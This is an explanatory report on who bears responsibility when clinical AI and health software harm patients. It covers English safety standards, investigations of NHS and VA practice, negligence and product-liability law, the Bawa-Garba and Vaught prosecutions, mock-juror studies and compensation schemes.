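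In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model. Epic's spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that critical studies had mostly tested its first-generation models and that the company advises customers to validate models locally. That is good advice, but someone at each hospital has to be responsible for doing it. Regularly comparing alerts with later diagnoses could have revealed the problem at many hospitals well before 2021.

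### England's standards for makers and hospitals

England already requires safety cases for health software. Standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. Both standards require organisations to keep a *hazard log*, which lists each hazard, its possible effects and the controls on it. They must also write a safety case and appoint a *clinical safety officer*. The manufacturer gives its safety case report to the hospital, which writes its own case for how it will set up and use the software.

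The clinical safety officer who leads this work is a registered health professional, but the standards do not specify where the officer must be registered. Safehand (2025), a consultancy, questions whether someone with no knowledge of the NHS can realistically oversee a safety assessment there. The officer describes the risks, and the hospital's executives decide whether to go ahead. This division of accountability is sensible if the officer has enough time to find the hazards and the executives read the officer's findings.

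The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) argues that conventional safety methods assume software behaves in a stable and repeatable way, which AI may not. It proposes that the safety case and hazard log also include evidence about why a model makes its predictions.

NHS England is revising both standards. According to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted to keep them mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier products. The groups said that the standards did not adequately cover AI or monitoring after launch, and that compliance checks were too weak. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England does not appear to have published its response yet, so the 2018 versions still apply.

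### Who checks that hospitals and suppliers comply

In May 2026, HSSIB, England's national safety investigator, published *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, which examined how the standards work in practice. HSSIB used Leveson's methods to map who was responsible for the safety of prescribing software, and found that no national body oversaw or enforced compliance with the standards.

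Staff at NHS England thought the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, was responsible for enforcing the standards, but the Commission told HSSIB that it did not enforce them. It might confirm that a safety case existed, but was unlikely to assess one because that takes technical expertise. Suppliers joined the NHS's approved purchasing list by declaring that they met the standards, and the list's operator did not check these declarations. Some people still assumed that a product on the list was safe.

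Hospitals could not easily fill the gap. Some suppliers refused to share safety documents until the hospital had signed a contract, when it had little leverage. After an upgrade, suppliers sometimes sent only a list of changes instead of an updated safety case.

Responsibility was also unclear once a hospital had changed the software's settings. Several suppliers told HSSIB that their responsibility ended at that point, even though they had designed the software for hospitals to adapt. In civil aviation, the manufacturer has to approve any change to safety-critical software, including its configuration.

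An earlier investigation involved a hospital that had adapted adult prescribing software for use with children without clearly understanding the new hazards. Over one weekend, a four-year-old girl received five doses of a blood-thinning drug, each ten times the intended amount. A scan later showed a new bleed in her brain. A safety case for the original software would have provided little information about this risk, because the context had changed.

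HSSIB recommended external checks on some of the relevant standards, more support for hospitals, and a review of whether the Commission's inspections should cover DCB0160. Its evidence concerns prescribing software, but many of the same suppliers, hospitals and regulators will also have to manage clinical AI.

### Chatbots at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The VA gives staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patients' information. The VA's inspector general found in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) that staff were using them for clinical work without adequate safeguards. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing clinical notes.

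The VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as "high-impact". That classification requires testing before launch, continuing monitoring and human oversight. The VA had not classed the chatbots this way, although staff used them for much the same purpose. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

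In January 2026, after the inspectors' preliminary warning, the VA's press secretary said that staff always made the decisions about care, according to FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain how staff would notice that an allergy was missing from a fluent summary. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which researchers found invented content at a rate of 1.5% and omissions at 3.5%, and classed 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as major.

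The inspectors searched the VA's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were safe, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not tell which notes a chatbot had helped to write. Someone investigating a wrong diagnosis might therefore never learn that a chatbot had contributed to it.

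The VA accepted two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. Its patient safety centre has joined the group that assesses AI. The VA plans to define acceptable clinical uses, test the tools before and during use, and track AI-related incidents, with a target date of April 2027. Until those changes are in place, individual clinicians bear much of the risk and have no data on how often the tools fail.

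### Paperwork and advocacy

Critics object that people can end up writing safety cases because the rules require them and then never reading them. Safety cases can also become advocacy, because the people who write them usually want the product approved. Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence, when they should look for ways it could cause harm.

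The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

HSSIB found signs of similar problems in the NHS. Suppliers said hospitals asked checklist-style questions about the standards, which could give "false reassurance". Some clinical safety officers had too little time for the work. NHS England promised national templates for AI scribes in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Such templates could save hospitals effort, but they could also encourage people to copy answers without thinking about their own wards.

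Defenders can reply that these are faults in how people write and check safety cases. A written claim at least gives outsiders something to challenge, as when the Michigan researchers challenged Epic's figures. The NHS focus groups concluded that no existing standard could replace DCB0129 and DCB0160, but the groups included clinical safety officers and others who work with these standards, so they may have been inclined to keep them.

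A stronger reply is to make safety cases depend on tests that the supplier does not control. The English programme ePRaSE tests how well hospitals' prescribing systems catch dangerous prescriptions. It found large differences between hospitals using the same supplier's software, which the supplier's safety case could not have revealed. A hospital could also pay an independent reviewer to look for reasons the supplier's safety claims might be false, and require the supplier to respond to each one. This would cost more than a checklist, so it makes most sense for tools that could kill someone if they failed.

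There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases make clinical AI safer. Researchers could test this using models with known faults, such as the sepsis model that recommended less treatment as lactate rose. Some teams would write a safety case for each model, while others would spend the same number of hours trying to make it fail. If the teams writing safety cases found fewer faults, hospitals would do better to spend more of their time on testing.

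## Where law and regulation place responsibility

Even a well-tested tool will harm some patients, and courts and regulators then have to decide who pays and whether anyone deserves punishment. They come closest to the systems view in compensation claims, where the hospital usually pays for its staff's mistakes, but criminal courts still mostly judge the conduct of individuals.

### A missed tumour in the civil courts

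Suppose an English hospital uses software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. After an update, the software starts to miss small tumours in images from one type of scanner. The supplier has received complaints from other hospitals but sends this one only a list of changes. A radiologist with many X-rays to read sees no mark on a patient's image and reports it as clear. A year later, doctors find a lung cancer that has spread.

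A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care, fall below the standard expected of someone in their position, and cause harm as a result. English judges consider whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported what the doctor did (the *Bolam* test) and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis (*Bolitho*). This approach resembles Reason's substitution test but compares the doctor with responsible colleagues rather than typical ones, so a bad habit is not automatically excused because it is common.

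In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI. The taskforce expects existing legal principles to cover most cases, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A radiologist would risk liability if she did not understand the tool or failed to check its output. She could be negligent for refusing to use a tool that is good at finding cancer. But if she relied on the software reasonably, she did not breach her duty, and the claim against her fails even if the software was wrong.

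The patient also has to prove that careful treatment would probably have led to a better outcome. In 2005 the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose chance of long-term survival had fallen from 42% to 25% after a doctor failed to refer him. He would probably not have been cured even with a prompt referral, so the delay did not legally cause him to lose a cure.

**The hospital's liability.** An employer is *vicariously liable* for negligence by its staff in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. An NHS trust also has a *non-delegable duty* to its patients, which means it remains responsible for careful treatment even when others provide part of that treatment. Clyde & Co therefore think a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective. The hospital in the example could also be negligent itself if nobody tested the update or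 trained the radiologist.

NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, considers claims involving AI far more likely to be made against the treating organisation than the software's developer. Its schemes cover clinical negligence involving AI, including when staff use unapproved AI in their NHS work. NHS doctors therefore do not usually pay the compensation themselves, which limits how far they can become liability sinks. They can still face disciplinary hearings, regulatory proceedings or prosecution, and the schemes do not cover the cost of defending criminal charges for gross negligence.

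The Consumer Protection Act 1987 requires producers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the producer was not negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Software on its own does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a product. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with built-in AI might be covered but that a chatbot might not. Patients harmed by the same software could therefore have different rights, depending on whether the hospital bought it as part of a scanner or separately.

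The patient could still sue the supplier in negligence for failing to warn, but would need evidence about complaints from other hospitals. The hospital could try to recover its costs from the supplier through their contract or the law on sharing liability.

Medical Protection, a membership organisation that supports doctors facing claims, wants the government to reform product liability. It is concerned that doctors could face claims both for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes the Taskforce's argument for negligence law, that judges can adapt it to the facts of each case. That flexibility is useful when several people contributed to the harm, but it does not help a patient who cannot prove that any of them was careless. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the 1987 Act and planned to consult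 the public in the second half of 2026.

### The prosecution of Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a senior trainee in paediatrics, diagnosed a stomach infection and gave him fluids, and he seemed to improve. His X-ray showed a chest infection, but she did not look at it until more than two hours after it was ready, so his antibiotics were late. She left his usual heart drug off his chart but did not tell anyone to withhold it, and he received a dose shortly before he collapsed. During the resuscitation she briefly mistook him for another patient and told the team to stop, although this did not affect the outcome.

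She had recently returned from more than a year of maternity leave and was covering for an absent colleague. A computer failure delayed the blood results. The consultant in charge was teaching in another city until the afternoon and did not examine Jack after she told him about the abnormal results. The ward was also short of permanent nurses.

In 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba and an agency nurse, Isabel Amaro, of gross negligence manslaughter, which requires conduct so bad that it amounts to a crime. Both received two-year suspended prison sentences. A professional tribunal then suspended Bawa-Garba for a year rather than striking her off, partly because of the hospital's failures. Her regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August, ruling that the tribunal could consider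 the system's failures when choosing a sanction. She later returned to practice.

Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used her written reflections about the case as evidence against her. Medical Protection, which represented her, said the jury never saw them, but the belief alone could discourage doctors from writing honestly about mistakes. In 2018, a government review by Norman Williams recommended giving clearer guidance on when to prosecute, preventing regulators from demanding doctors' reflections, and ending the GMC's right to appeal against tribunal decisions. Ministers accepted the recommendations, but the GMC still had that right six years later.

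### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to get a sedative called Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The drug cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, so Vaught did not find it when she typed "VE". She used an override, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed warnings on the screen and on the vial's cap. She also had to mix the drug from powder, although Versed comes as a liquid. She gave the injection and left without monitoring Murphey, who stopped breathing and died the next day.

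Vaught testified that overrides were routine at the time because a new record system was causing delays. The imaging area had no barcode scanner to check the drug, and the cabinet displayed powerful drugs after a user typed only two letters. Vaught admitted her mistake immediately, but Vanderbilt did not report the error to regulators as it should have. Federal inspectors learned of it from an anonymous tip in 2018.

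In 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She had already lost her nursing licence, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Vanderbilt. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law that protects health workers from prosecution for most errors, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful or malicious conduct. The two main American manufacturers of drug cabinets developed software that requires staff to type five letters of a drug's name, although one initially let hospitals decide whether to turn it on.

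### Whether prosecution is justified

Supporters of prosecution can point out that a driver who kills someone through extreme carelessness may go to prison, and that a family has no obvious reason to accept less when a nurse does the same. Jurors in both cases heard about the system's failures and still convicted. Without criminal law, employers and professional regulators would be left to deal with the worst conduct, and they may protect their own. Tennessee's health department initially took no action against Vaught and reversed its decision only after the case became public.

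Reason's tests do not fully excuse Vaught either. Many colleagues would have used the override, but fewer would have missed the warnings, mixed a powder when they expected a liquid, and then left the patient alone. The hospital made the override easy to use, but she had several later chances to notice the mistake.

The strongest argument against prosecuting her is that punishment works by deterring choices, and she did not know she was holding the wrong drug. The threat of prison is unlikely to make an inattentive person notice a label, but it may stop other nurses from admitting errors. Prosecution can also leave the hazard in place. In 2003 a doctor pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the 2001 vincristine injection in Nottingham, yet the NHS did not require hospitals to finish switching to safer connectors until 2025.

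British prosecutors can charge an organisation with corporate manslaughter, which fits the systems view better than charging individuals. They have to prove a gross breach of duty in which senior management played a substantial part, and that is difficult when the harm resulted from many people's small decisions. The first two NHS trusts to face the charge were both acquitted of it, in 2016 and 2025. A small clinical team is therefore easier to convict than a large hospital, even when the hospital had more control over the danger.

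### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, jurors also decide many civil claims against doctors. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor followed or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice.

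In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), 1,334 American adults each read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
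|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who missed something the AI had found fared clearly worse than those who had no AI. They got little or no protection when the AI missed it too. Telling participants about false alarms helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain-bleed case. The difference was smaller in the cancer case and could be due to chance.

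If real juries think this way, a radiologist has a reason to act on every AI warning, even one she believes is wrong. Doing so would prevent some missed diagnoses but also lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. A hospital that records its software's false-alarm rate could give her a better defence and more freedom to use her judgement.

Participants in such experiments read a short summary of the case, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the case together. The results are also weak evidence about England, where judges almost always decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

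### The UK's National Commission

Reform in the UK is likely to follow the advice of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026). The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, set up the Commission in September 2025 as an independent group of clinicians, regulators and technology experts. Its call for evidence closed in February 2026 with 761 responses. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, 73% of respondents disagreed that current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance standards.

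Opinions on liability differed more. In the MHRA (2026) summary, 75% of patients and members of the public called existing law unfit for AI, compared with about half of health professionals. Most industry respondents (62%) thought the law worked in most cases but left gaps. Respondents did not agree on who should be liable when a professional overrides correct advice or follows wrong advice. People chose whether to respond, so the percentages do not represent the whole public.

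The Commission made 44 recommendations in September 2026. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports its principle on accountability as being that nobody should be left responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. This is close to the conditions of knowledge and control that philosophers set for responsibility.

The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to specify who is responsible for each risk control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also wants the health department to work with organisations across the UK to ensure that patients can obtain redress if care falls below a reasonable standard.

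New models would receive staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and strict limits, and the regulator would authorise it more fully once it had performed safely. Monitoring would continue throughout the product's life, and the public could search for safety information about particular devices. HTN adds that manufacturers would have clear ways to report declining performance and could face fines for breaking the rules.

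In the X-ray example, these changes could reveal the other hospitals' complaints before the patient's scan, but they would not give the patient a new right to sue the software company. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomes the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become liability sinks but criticises it for making no specific recommendation on product liability law. Medical Protection has an interest in moving costs away from its members, but the gap it describes is real. Better contracts can settle which organisation ultimately pays, but the patient still needs a valid claim against one of them. Contracts also depend on bargaining power, which hospitals may lack, as HSSIB found with prescribing software.

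The government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Strengthening accountability is one of ten priorities for the next year (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026), but the response does not immediately change the law. A health bill now before Parliament would allow ministers to create a licensing system for medical devices. Under that system, the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies (Arnold & Porter, *Virtual And Digital Health Digest*, 2026).

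### Rules in the European Union and the United States

The EU is closing the gap in product liability with its revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient with the missed tumour would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A company can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

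The directive makes such a claim easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the software was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Software already on the market generally stays under the older rules, so for several years patients' rights may depend on when the software went on the market.

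The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Developers have to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. Hospitals have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties match the criteria for fair accountability better than just telling people to check the output.

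The EU AI Act's rules for AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and member states' governments backed a new date of August 2028. The Commission has also proposed moving most of the requirements for medical devices from the Act into medical device law, so the details could still change.

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision support depends partly on whether clinicians can check it. Under a law passed in 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

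- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The X-ray tool doesn't meet the first condition, so it remains a device. A program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes could be exempt. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

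The exemption makes sense for simple tools, such as one that displays a guideline and the patient's relevant results. For more complex AI, it depends on professionals being able to tell when a recommendation is wrong by reviewing the reasons for it. Doctors who were given wrong advice in the trials often failed to recognize that it was wrong.

### Moving the cost of harm

Who pays compensation also affects who has a reason to prevent the next injury. Suppose the flaw in the X-ray software will cause injuries that lead to £2 million in compensation. The supplier could fix it for £500,000. The hospitals cannot change the code, but for £1.5 million they could have a second radiologist read every X-ray, which would prevent half of the injuries.

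If the hospitals pay all the compensation, a second reading would cost them £1.5 million and save only £1 million, and the supplier has no direct financial reason to act. If the supplier pays, it can spend £500,000 to avoid £2 million. This is the best argument for developer liability when the fault lies in the software.

The incentive weakens if few patients claim. If only one in ten claimed, the supplier would expect to pay £200,000, which is less than the cost of fixing the flaw. Strict liability could also discourage small companies from selling useful tools. If the supplier had to pay for every injury, including those caused by poor local set-up, hospitals would have less reason to test the software themselves.

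**Hospital liability** is simpler for patients, who can claim without first working out which company or staff member was at fault. A hospital that expects to pay also has reason to choose suppliers carefully and demand an indemnity, a promise that the supplier will cover its losses. Hospital liability works best for large hospitals with the expertise to detect faults and the bargaining power to pass the cost on to suppliers.

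Evidence from ordinary malpractice claims should limit expectations of either approach. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found that greater liability was generally not associated with better care. But most of the research concerned doctors and hospitals, and companies that can fix a fault once for every customer may respond more strongly to liability.

**Insurance** spreads the cost of rare, expensive injuries. It can weaken the incentive to prevent them unless insurers charge safer organisations less, and even then organisations may exaggerate how safe they are. NHS Resolution returns part of maternity units' contributions if they complete ten safety actions. Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust received nearly £1 million under the scheme in 2018, although inspectors found serious failings in its maternity care, and it later had to repay the money. For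 AI, Clyde & Co warn of policies that neither clearly cover nor exclude harm from AI-assisted decisions, which could leave a hospital uninsured without knowing it.

New Zealand has used **no-fault compensation** for accidents since 1974. A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), pays for treatment, rehabilitation and up to 80% of lost earnings. In return, patients generally cannot sue for compensation for injuries it covers. Since 2005, patients injured by treatment have not had to show that someone made an error. The scheme also covers the failure of equipment used in treatment, which could plausibly include software. If clinicians missed a tumour, ACC would still consider whether they should have found it, but the patient would not have to prove negligence in court.

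This system separates compensation from accountability. The Health and Disability Commissioner investigates complaints, and professional bodies can discipline clinicians. Staff can therefore explain a mistake without exposing their hospital to a lawsuit, but they may still worry about a complaint.

New Zealand's no-fault compensation scheme does not charge hospitals higher levies if they injure more patients, so it gives them little financial reason to improve. Peter Davis and colleagues found adverse events in 12.9% of hospital admissions there in 1998, within the range that similar studies reported in Britain and Australia. The comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that removing most lawsuits made care much safer or much more dangerous.

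A no-fault scheme for AI could restore the incentive to prevent injuries by charging suppliers and hospitals levies that rise with the number of injuries linked to their tools. It would need reliable records of which software contributed to each injury. It would also have to reward honest reporting, or hospitals and suppliers would have a reason to hide injuries.
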